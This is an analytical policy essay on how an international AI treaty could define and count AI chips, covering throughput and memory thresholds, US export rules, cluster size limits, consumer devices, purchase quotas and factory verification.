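TPP alone is a reasonable measure if the parties to a treaty are concerned only with large training runs. If they also want to limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run, they need a memory limit too, because a chip with a low TPP, such as the H20, can still run many copies. They could record memory bandwidth alongside TPP and total each separately. They should include memory that a chip reaches over links, or designers will move the memory there.

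## Which chips count as capable of AI work?

"There isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips," Scher and colleagues write in their commentary on MIRI's draft treaty. This is because AI shares its arithmetic with a lot of other software. Training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Games also multiply matrices to rotate a scene as the player moves, weather models to solve equations, and phones to sharpen photographs. Many games also run a small neural network that fills in extra pixels, so a gaming card needs AI circuits even if its owner only plays games.

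AI differs from some of these uses in the length of the numbers it needs. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI works well with 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but its newer Blackwell Ultra performs little more than one trillion, because Nvidia used the space for arithmetic on shorter numbers. This difference helps an inspector tell a recent AI chip from a scientific one, but not from a gaming or phone chip, because games and phones also use short numbers.

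### Three limits applied to eleven chips

The table shows the Total Processing Performance (TPP) of eleven chips, calculated from the manufacturers' published speeds. TPP is the US legal measure of throughput. The first six chips are for AI work in data centres. One of them, from the American company Groq, has no separate memory chips and keeps the model in memory on the processor.

| Chip | Sold as | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
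|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Data-centre AI chip | 60,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | Data-centre AI chip | 36,900 | 192 | 7.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | Data-centre AI chip | 15,840 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Data-centre AI chip | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Groq LPU (first generation) | Data-centre AI chip | 6,000 | 0.23, on the chip | 80 |
| Nvidia H20 | Data-centre AI chip | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
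| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation card | 8,000 | 96 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming card | 6,700 | 32 | 1.8 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | Server processor | 4,200 | Up to 3,000 | 0.84 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Laptop processor | 1,350 | Up to 128 | 0.26 |
| Apple A18 Pro | Phone processor | 350 | 8 | 0.06 |

Suppose that a good rule would catch the first six and leave the other five alone. Three possible limits give these results:

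| Limit | Wrongly catches | Wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | RTX PRO 6000, RTX 5090 | H20 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more | RTX PRO 6000, RTX 5090, Xeon 6980P | None |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and 2 TB/s or more from separate memory chips | None | Ascend 950PR, Groq LPU |

The main US threshold is 4,800, and whether the Intel processor exceeds it depends on the clock speed. Each of its 128 cores can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle, which gives a score of 4,200 at the base speed of 2 GHz. If all the cores could do this at their 3.2 GHz turbo speed, the score would be 6,700, the same as the gaming card's. A rule based on the theoretical maximum would class an ordinary server processor as an AI chip, unless Intel could show that the chip can't sustain that speed.

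Lowering the limit to 1,600 covers all six AI chips, but it also covers mid-range gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5070, which launched at $549, scores about 1,980, almost exactly the same as the V100, Nvidia's main AI training chip from 2017.

The third limit catches no ordinary product, but it misses two chips, the only two of the six made in factories that use no EUV machines. SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR with DUV, and Groq's chip is made on a 14 nm process that predates EUV. A country without EUV machines is likely to be short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) too, as China is, so its designers have a reason to build chips that don't need it. A memory requirement added to spare gaming cards would exempt those chips.

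Changing the thresholds helps only a little. Lowering the bandwidth requirement to 1.5 TB/s covers the Ascend but also both Nvidia cards. Adding a minimum memory size of 64 GB then excludes the gaming card, but not the workstation card. Neither change covers Groq's chip. Counting on-chip memory wouldn't solve this, because any minimum low enough to include Groq's 230 MB would also include the Intel processor, which has 504 MB of on-chip cache.

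A drafter could also join the tests with "or", covering any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 or a memory bandwidth of at least 2 TB/s. That would cover all six AI chips, including the H20, which meets the bandwidth test. It would also wrongly cover the two Nvidia cards and possibly the Intel processor. This seems the better choice for a treaty, because the parties can exempt gaming cards later but may never learn about a cluster of chips that nobody had to declare.

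Scher and colleagues suggest two physical signs for recognising AI chips, a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. All eleven chips in the same table have some form of matrix circuit, even the phone chip. HBM is still a good sign when present, but the Groq chip has none, and the Ascend 950PR probably has none either.

### Why throughput alone misleads

A chip with modest throughput but fast memory can be very useful for AI work, because training a model and generating text from it put different demands on the hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB of memory. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read all 70 GB and perform about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total.

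An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the 70-gigabyte model from memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second, but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. With a single user, its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

Huawei has announced two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same arithmetic speed. By the same calculation, the 950PR in the table could write at most 23 tokens per second for one user. The 950DT, which has HBM and reads memory at 4 TB/s, could write 57. The H100 could write 48, despite having twice the 950DT's TPP. A throughput limit would treat the two Ascends identically, and both score far below the H100 on that measure.

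The 950DT's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the model once to produce a token for each of them, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows. On these figures, the H100 overtakes the 950DT at around 150 simultaneous users. In practice the 950DT might stay ahead with more users than that, because each conversation also takes up memory. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 GB left for conversations and the 950DT has 74 GB.

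Training shares each read of the model among many more tokens. A training step might process a million tokens at once, at about six operations per parameter for each token, for a total of 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 at full speed would take about three and a half minutes to do that arithmetic, but only a fiftieth of a second to read the model. The chip also has to read the model more than once and handle a lot of intermediate data, but arithmetic still takes most of the time.

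That supports Scher and colleagues' decision to measure only operations per second. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives memory more weight. It notes that higher memory bandwidth also allows training of larger models and makes better use of each chip. Higher bandwidth especially helps "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so do less arithmetic relative to the memory they occupy.

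Training methods have also come to depend more on memory. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Much of the computing time can go into generating the text of the attempts. A country could do that part on chips with low TPP and fast memory, and save its best chips for the rest. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so there is reason to measure memory even in a treaty that covers only training.

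The decision also rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement that, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That may change. If running a model can itself speed up dangerous research, the number of copies a country can run matters about as much as what it can train, and that number depends in large part on memory.

### What the existing definitions catch

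The US exempts chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which spares most gaming cards, including the RTX 5070. Nvidia can also design chips to fit under that limit. In China it sells the RTX 5090 D, a slower version of the 5090 with a TPP of about 4,750.

Marketing is a weak guide to what the hardware can do. Nvidia's RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 use the same die, but the PRO 6000 has more of it switched on and three times as much memory. Nvidia also sells a server edition of the PRO 6000 with a different cooling system. If a treaty relied on marketing, a seller could move a chip from one legal category to another by changing its cooler and how it is marketed. Buyers can also modify the hardware themselves. Workshops in China have refitted older gaming cards with twice the memory and with coolers suited to servers.

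**Throughput alone** avoids these arguments because a chip's score doesn't depend on who buys it. Its weakness is that it can miss the H20 and any other chip whose designer cuts arithmetic speed but keeps the memory. It also gives the H100 and the H200 the same score, although the H200 has 141 GB of memory, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the H100 has 80 GB.

**Throughput plus memory.** The main example in law is the January licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which sets ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. A chip that exceeds either ceiling does not qualify for case-by-case review, so the rule works like the "or" version above, with much higher limits. But its memory test covers only dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type used in HBM and in ordinary memory chips. Groq's on-chip memory is a different type, so its 80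 TB/s, ten times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, would count as zero.

A treaty that copied the idea should cover memory of any type, with one more condition to exclude ordinary processors, whose small caches are also very fast. It could count on-chip memory only when a chip has no other memory large enough to hold a model. That condition is clumsy, but chips like Groq's are still rare enough for a technical body to examine individually. A single Groq LPU is also of little use for large models, since a 70 GB model would need at least 305 of them.

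### The foundry rule: controlled unless shown otherwise

All three definitions assume that someone knows what the chip can do, but the foundry, the contract factory that makes it, often doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security found in January 2025 that customers might misstate a chip's performance, that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing the design, and that even a foundry with the design file could find performance hard to judge. The bureau had reason to worry, since TSMC had already made millions of dies that ended up with Huawei.

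In earlier guidance, the bureau had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Customers could get around this by ordering a die with slightly fewer transistors and having another company package it into a faster product. The bureau also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits.

The 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof by presuming that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. The bureau chose the process node because a foundry always knows which process it is using.

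Approved and authorised designers can overcome the presumption by vouching for a chip's performance. The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony. Otherwise, either the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging companies must attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can do this only if it packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries.

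The count covers all the advanced logic dies in the finished package, so splitting a design into several dies in the same package doesn't lower it. If a quick estimate from the die's area is too high, the foundry can make a more accurate one from the layout file.

Transistor count is easier to check than throughput, but it is a rough substitute. Groq's chip has 26.8 billion transistors, which puts it below the limit, yet its TPP of 6,000 is well above the main export threshold. It is an advanced AI chip, although the bureau thought it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be one. The attestation wouldn't make the chip legal to export without a licence, since the ordinary throughput limits still apply, but the foundry would no longer be alerted that the chip might need one. The opposite error occurs with Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor whose 92 billion transistors are more than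 an H100 has, but which has a small fraction of the throughput. Apple avoids the problem only because it is an approved designer.

False positives mainly hurt designers without that status. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS by one of its researchers and a former TSMC lawyer, says the rule reached further than the industry had expected. A low-performance chip could lose its export permission simply because nobody the US government trusted would vouch for it. The paper also warns that foundries have to collect much of the evidence, and that the bureau may lack the capacity to enforce such complex provisions.

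For a while it was also unclear whether the rule still applied. After the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the related AI Diffusion Rule, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to confirm that foundries still had to check their customers. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) settled the question in November. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry presumption.

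The change removes the two transistor-count routes for some designers, who now have to rely on approved or authorised status. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that it affects designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, designers with parent companies there, and designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Washington wanted to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

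Companies headquartered in China can't get that status, so for them the presumption is now close to a licence requirement for every advanced logic chip. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor made by TSMC, has about 19 billion transistors and would have passed the old test easily. According to 이's account of the new rule, TSMC would have to treat it as a data-centre AI chip. The new rule closes a loophole but classifies Chinese-designed chips less accurately. That may suit an export control aimed at China, but it would be hard to justify in a treaty China had signed.

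A treaty could still use the reversed burden of proof. Inspectors at a foundry could presume that every large die made on an advanced process is an AI chip until its designer shows them the design. The treaty would have to drop the list of trusted companies, because China and the United States wouldn't take the word of each other's chip designers, such as Huawei and Nvidia. It would also need a lower transistor limit, because the V100 has only 21 billion transistors and would fall below the current one.

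Drafters should avoid copying the 2025 text directly. It sets higher transistor limits for chips without HBM in 2027 and from 2029 onward but does not cover 2028. Under one paragraph, foundries must presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are controlled, which is the reverse of the bureau's explanation of the rule.

### Analogue and optical chips

Some companies are developing processors that do matrix arithmetic with electrical currents or beams of light instead of digital circuits. There is little evidence so far that these processors can replace ordinary AI chips. The American company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its optical processor had run several neural networks at 65.5 trillion operations per second, at roughly 16-bit precision. That is a TPP of about 1,050, which is lower than that of the laptop processor in the table.

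The current legal wording may miss analogue and optical chips, which could become important for AI work. The US limits apply to chips with "one or more digital processing units", and a purely analogue or optical chip has none. The accompanying list of examples does include "in-memory processors", some of which are analogue, so an official could argue for a broader reading. Under MIRI's draft, only chips made at 28 nm or below can count as AI chips, but much older factories can make optical circuits, because the channels that guide the light are hundreds of nanometres wide. Both texts could close these gaps by covering any device that multiplies matrices above a given speed, regardless of its physics or process node.

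### Consumer graphics cards

Critics of MIRI's draft say that its supporters make the H100 look more exotic than it is by comparing it with the central processors in home computers instead of with gaming cards. The criticism has merit. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card is nearly as fast as an H100, at 56 trillion operations per second against 67 trillion. In the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI uses, the H100 is faster, but only about four times as fast as the 5080 and 2.4 times as fast as the RTX 5090. Memory is often the bigger difference. The 5090 has 32 GB, so it would take three of them to hold the 70 GB model used above.

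One of the draft's contributors has replied that the comparison with home computers still matters because it shows how much of a burden the treaty would be. The contributor argues that society could live with restrictions on the very best gaming cards, but that restricting laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. The contributor also accepts that powerful desktop cards marketed for AI would probably count as AI chips, and leaves the exact boundary to the treaty's technical body.

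Scher and colleagues also point out that few individuals own enough chips to reach the monitoring limit, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They say nobody would reach it by accident with a few old consoles, and they are right about consoles, since it would take about 770 PlayStation 5s.

Gaming cards can exceed the limit for less than a sixth of the price of H100s. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s would be enough, and they would cost $76,000 at their launch price of $1,999 each. But very few people own 38 of them, and together they would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as fifteen electric heaters. If the parties later halved the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, 19 cards would exceed it, but that would still affect hardly any private individuals.

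Businesses have a stronger complaint. A gaming café with 40 top-end computers would exceed the limit, and so would many animation studios and university laboratories. A shop with 38 boxed cards in its stockroom might too, because the draft covers "any set of AI chips", even if they are not in use. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters could move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. That could probably work for an animation studio, but it makes no sense for a café or a shop.

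Server processors could cause more trouble than gaming cards. If they count, 61 of the Intel chips in the table together exceed the limit, and 31 ordinary two-processor servers hold that many. Many company server rooms would then need inspections, though few do any AI training. The draft lets the technical body use lighter checks where AI work is unlikely, but someone would still have to declare and visit every site.

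Read literally, the draft's definition of a networked cluster includes phones, because it covers "chips" that "are physically co-located" and sets no minimum speed for each chip. About 725 phones with Apple's A18 Pro have the combined throughput of 16 H100s, so the phones in a football stadium crowd would qualify many times over. No government would enforce the definition that way, but a treaty shouldn't rely on inspectors to ignore its text.

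A minimum score per chip would solve much of this. If the treaty counted only chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, or with very fast memory, it would exclude phones and most consoles and laptops but still cover the V100 and the H20. It would also cover Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro, which scores about 2,400. However, someone could try to build a cluster entirely from chips below the minimum.

Gaming cards, consoles and server processors above the minimum would need a separate exemption, which should depend on how the owner uses them. Exempting every gaming card by name would also exempt a cluster of a thousand in a warehouse, which the treaty ought to cover. The parties could instead exempt consoles and cards that are in shops, or that people use one at a time to play or work, and require a declaration once an owner installs more than 16 H100-equivalents in racks. For server processors, they could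 ask for a declaration but send inspectors only if the site also has AI accelerators or shows signs of AI training.

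## What happens when many chips below the limit are used together?

A limit on each chip's speed does little to restrain a buyer who can afford thousands of chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 US export limits. One H20 would need more than 4,000 years to do the computation reportedly used to train GPT-4, but 10,000 could do it in about five months. A rule that limits chips individually therefore also needs a limit on how many an owner can run together without declaring them.

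Both H20 figures come from this formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. It also tends to fall as a cluster grows, so doubling the number of chips cuts training time by slightly less than half. The H20 figures assume 8-bit numbers and a utilisation of 50 percent.

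### Two years on sixteen H100s

MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents. To show what an owner could do at exactly that limit, Scher and colleagues also assume 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. A run of 10²² FLOP, the level above which the draft requires approval, would take

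10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows, would take a hundred times as long, or two years. The owner couldn't lower the count by using lower-precision numbers, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

Published training runs suggest that 50 percent of peak speed is a high estimate. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model at about 47 percent of its chips' peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek reported roughly 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training of V3, which implies about 17 percent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. At 17 percent, 16 H100s would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

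Older and consumer chips can be slower still, even when their Total Processing Performance (TPP) adds up to the same limit. Each pool in this table has about the TPP of 16 H100s, and the times all assume 50 percent utilisation.

| Pool | Usable speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,980 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 107 H20s | 296 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
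| 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards | 419 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 127 V100s | 125 | 15 days | 4 years |

The V100 takes twice as long because it has no fast circuits for 8-bit training. TPP counts its full 16-bit speed, but the chip can't double that speed by switching to 8-bit numbers. The V100s would also use nearly seven times as much electricity as the H100s for the same run. Nvidia's gaming cards slow to half speed when they keep running totals in 32 bits, as training usually requires. They also lack the fast links of data-centre chips, so 50 percent is probably too high for them.

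A patient government could still wait two years. Developers normally avoid such long runs because a rival who starts a year later with better chips and methods would finish first. A treaty that froze chips and methods would remove that reason. The 16-chip limit therefore works only if the other parties have a good chance of finding an illegal run before it finishes.

### Why 16 and not 64?

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s per cluster after considering how it would affect hobbyists, how much it would slow illegal training, and what inspectors could find. They think clusters of 100,000 H100s are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They knew a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, and left room to change it.

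They suggest that governments could start with the largest sites, for example by declaring all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and all those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters, which is probably why the draft sets a single deadline of 120 days.

One critic thought a limit of 16 H100s was too low and proposed 64. The critic calculated that 16 H100s, at 16-bit speed and 50 percent utilisation, would need 1,981 years to match one of the largest training runs of the time, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, that would fall to about 200 years. The critic considered 50 years long enough, so the limit could be four times as high.

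A contributor to the draft replied that most of the disagreement came from the size of training run each side assumed. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/500 of the critic's figure. The contributor also preferred to assume 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the banned level in six months.

The reply is sound if 10²⁴ FLOP is the right place for the ban, but the critic had challenged that too, by pointing out that much larger runs had not yet caused a catastrophe. The weaker part of the critic's case is the tenfold allowance for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would use up the allowance in just over two years unless the draft's ban on AI research held. (How a treaty could lower the limit in response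 is a separate question.)

A limit of 64 would allow 151 RTX 5090s in one place, enough for most gaming cafés and many animation studios. It wouldn't make enforcement much easier, since the search is already quite difficult at 100.

Developers can spread training across separate sites, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to the definition. The definition then also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total in 16 H100s.

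The memory limit also makes up for some of TPP's faults as a measure. It takes 108 H20s to exceed the throughput limit but only 14 to exceed the memory limit. The memory count seems to better reflect the H20's value for running large models. The drafters still need to define "accelerator memory". If it includes memory that a laptop's processor and graphics circuits share, eleven 128 GB laptops in one office would count as a covered cluster.

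### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Consumer devices are far weaker than AI chips, but there are billions of them. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that this estimate assumes an extremely determined organiser who has solved the technical problems of linking the devices and uses more of them to make up for the remaining inefficiency. He thinks the Chinese government could just about enlist that many devices, but not in secret.

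This estimate depends mainly on the inefficiency, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people use 7 billion phones and computers, and the average device performs 10 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a third of the speed of a recent iPhone. Seven percent would be about 500 million devices, which could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at only about 1 percent utilisation.

Such a low figure is plausible for phones, which have little memory and slow connections. Alexander adds that the largest successful decentralised training run, which used AI chips, had reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. But if someone found a way to reach 10 percent utilisation, the share of the world's devices needed would fall below 1 percent.

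The estimate is also less reassuring for MIRI's draft than for Plan A, because the draft bans much smaller runs. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the world's devices, or around a million. Gathering a million phones in secret still sounds very hard, but a government wouldn't need to enlist a large part of its population.

Gaming cards are a more realistic concern than phones. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. A stockpile of consumer cards would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, though not to keep up with the frontier. IAPS also expected the stockpile to supply at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so a country that makes AI chips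 has better options. The stockpile matters more for a treaty than for export controls, because training GPT-4 took about twenty times the computation that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

Plan A would cap or redesign consumer hardware only if production were heading for about twice today's level. According to Astral Codex Ten, that would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Governments could also do both, capping ordinary chips but not redesigned ones that can't train AI.

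The redesign would be difficult, because games and cameras use much of the same arithmetic as AI. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one model, and by the following year miners had got around it on the others. A cap would be easier to enforce, but it would raise the price of phones and laptops for people who have nothing to do with AI.

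### Would governments have to watch ordinary computers?

Some critics of Plan A have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected to registering powerful home servers and building restrictions into consumer chips. The reply was that the plan considers such measures only if consumer computing power grows rapidly.

Alexander replies that the rules apply to chip factories, large buyers such as Google, and data centres, and that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. He compares the rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Xanax still costs about $14 a month, and most people never notice the controls. He guesses that the chip industry is now about as regulated as the average American industry, and that Plan A would move it into the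 most heavily regulated 5 percent and raise AI chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

Alexander also argues that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. Banks can see where their customers shop, even for something as small as a sandwich. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user's violent conversations to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada. He concedes some drawbacks, including a temporary tax on consumer hardware and a ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

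This is a good answer for people who own one or two computers. But the drug comparison is weaker than it looks, because pharmacies also record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors can read. The equivalent for chips would be a record of who bought which gaming card. MIRI's draft comes closer to that than Plan A does. Under it, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, a threshold that three RTX 5090s exceed. But Scher and colleagues don't require owners to register every such chip, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters.

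Scher and colleagues also say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible. They use this to argue for restricting AI research, because if algorithms keep improving, home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough. On this view, governments can avoid monitoring home computers only if they restrict what researchers do, which many people would consider at least as serious a loss of freedom as the monitoring.

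A separate objection is that inspections could reveal what people do with AI, beyond which computers they own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, points out that inspectors would have physical access to nearly all AI use in readable form. If most business and political work comes to depend on AI, a government could read almost everything. Plan A would let some chips run under a promise to keep no records of users' conversations, but it caps the fully protected part at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, one millionth of the cap for chips with no such protection.

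One of Plan A's creators conceded that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share, but argued that the alternatives would be worse for privacy. The critic worried that governments could adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy rules, and the creator offered no mechanism to stop them. Alexander's comparison with drug factories doesn't address this worry either, since an inspector at a Xanax factory learns nothing about the patients. But a limit on cluster size doesn't itself require anyone to read conversations, because inspectors can count chips without seeing what users type.

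### Limits on total purchases

Governments can also limit how many chips a country or company buys. The Biden administration tried this in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which largely exempted close allies, kept the existing restrictions on countries such as China, and set quotas for most other countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a country could double its quota by aligning its export controls and security rules with those of the United States.

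Companies from countries with a quota could get a separate quota by passing a security review. The law firm Steptoe reports that an approved company could buy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with the limit rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Approved cloud companies from the allied group instead had limits on where they could put their AI computing power. They had to keep at least 75 percent of it in allied countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

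The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Critics had complained that it was too complicated and would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers. It had also annoyed Poland and Israel, allies on which it imposed quotas.

A possible replacement also failed. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the lowest tier, purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, would have gone through a simplified procedure. Larger projects would have needed advance approval.

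A draft that the Commerce Department withdrew on 13 March 2026 set conditions on purchases above 200,000 chips. Fudan University reports that the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and that the recipient would have had to invest in American AI. Freifeld, who covered the draft for Reuters, reports that either condition would have been enough. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

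The training-time formula puts these limits on a common scale. The figures in the last column apply if the buyer puts all the chips into one cluster and trains with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation.

| Limit | Size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, per cluster | 16 | 2 years |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per buyer per year | 1,700 | 7 days |
| 2026 draft, lowest tier (1,000 GB300s) | 3,800 | 5 days |
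| Diffusion Rule, per country | 50,000 | 6 hours |
| Diffusion Rule, approved company by 2027 | 320,000 | 53 minutes |
| 2026 draft, start of the top tier (200,000 GB300s) | 760,000 | 33 minutes |

American officials wanted to keep the largest AI projects in the United States or under friendly control, so they could tolerate clusters thousands of times larger than MIRI's limit. The country quota was loose even for that purpose, since a country with 50,000 H100s in one place could have completed a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

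The quotas also had two gaps that a treaty should avoid. Small orders didn't count toward a country's total computing power, so thirty buyers with 1,700 H100s each could together have received more in one year than the country's quota for three. Steptoe mentions a proposal by former officials to lower the small-order limit to about 500. Chips below the export threshold didn't count either. Rhodium Group gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the threshold.

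Under a less noticed provision, exporters who used a notification procedure for certain chips going to China had to state the combined TPP that the cluster receiving the chips would have once complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not limit that figure, but a treaty body could use the same information to spot a growing cluster before the chips arrived.

Purchase quotas can't replace a limit on clusters, because 50,000 chips spread among hundreds of hospitals and universities use up the same quota as 50,000 in one data centre. They also don't cover chips a country already owns or makes itself. MIRI's draft deals with domestic production by letting the United States and China jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth. The cap would apply to Chinese factories using DUV machines as well as to TSMC, and it would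 limit how much computing power a country could have ready if it left the treaty.

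## Can inspectors verify older factories and the throughput of chips?

Six companies run EUV machines, at roughly twenty sites, none of them in China. A treaty covering every factory that works at 28 nm or better would add between 100 and 350 sites, many of them Chinese. Inspectors could track chips through either kind of factory, because each production step leaves records. The harder problem is that even a very small diversion would matter. MIRI's draft starts monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents, which SMIC can print on two wafers.

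### How many factories, and where

The six companies are TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix, Micron and Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that aims to start production in 2027. Their EUV sites are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland. The American share is growing. *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026) lists a second TSMC factory in Arizona for this year and a Samsung factory in Texas due to open at the end of the year.

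For older processes, the best public figures are in the OECD's *The chip landscape*, an intergovernmental study with data from September 2025.

| Factories in production | Number | Largest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips below 20 nm | 48 | Taiwan, United States, China |
| Ordinary memory chips (DRAM and flash) | 79 | South Korea, China, Japan |
| Logic chips at 20 nm and older | 244 | China, Taiwan, Japan |
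| All chip factories, including research lines | 1,326 | |

Most factories in the first two rows use immersion DUV, as do those in the third row that work at about 40 nm or finer, so roughly 100 to 370 factories have immersion machines. The same range applies to factories at 28 nm or better if memory counts, and MIRI's wording, "at least as advanced as" 28 nm, seems to include it. The OECD couldn't tell what another 375 factories make, so they don't appear in any of the first three rows.

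A closer count for 28 nm isn't possible with commercial data. The OECD says one major database lists a single process per factory, often the finest, so a factory listed at 40 nm may also make chips at 65, 90 and 130 nm. The figures can therefore overstate advanced capacity. They put China's capacity below 20 nm at the equivalent of 173,000 standard wafers a month, almost four times what Patel and colleagues estimated for 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, though some of the difference is 14 nm production. But the OECD thinks its data probably underestimate China's total capacity, because Chinese companies disclose less.

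The choice of factories also affects whether a treaty looks fair. Washington would be unlikely to accept one that covered only EUV sites, because Chinese inspectors would visit factories in the United States and allied countries while nobody visited SMIC.

### Following a chip through the factory

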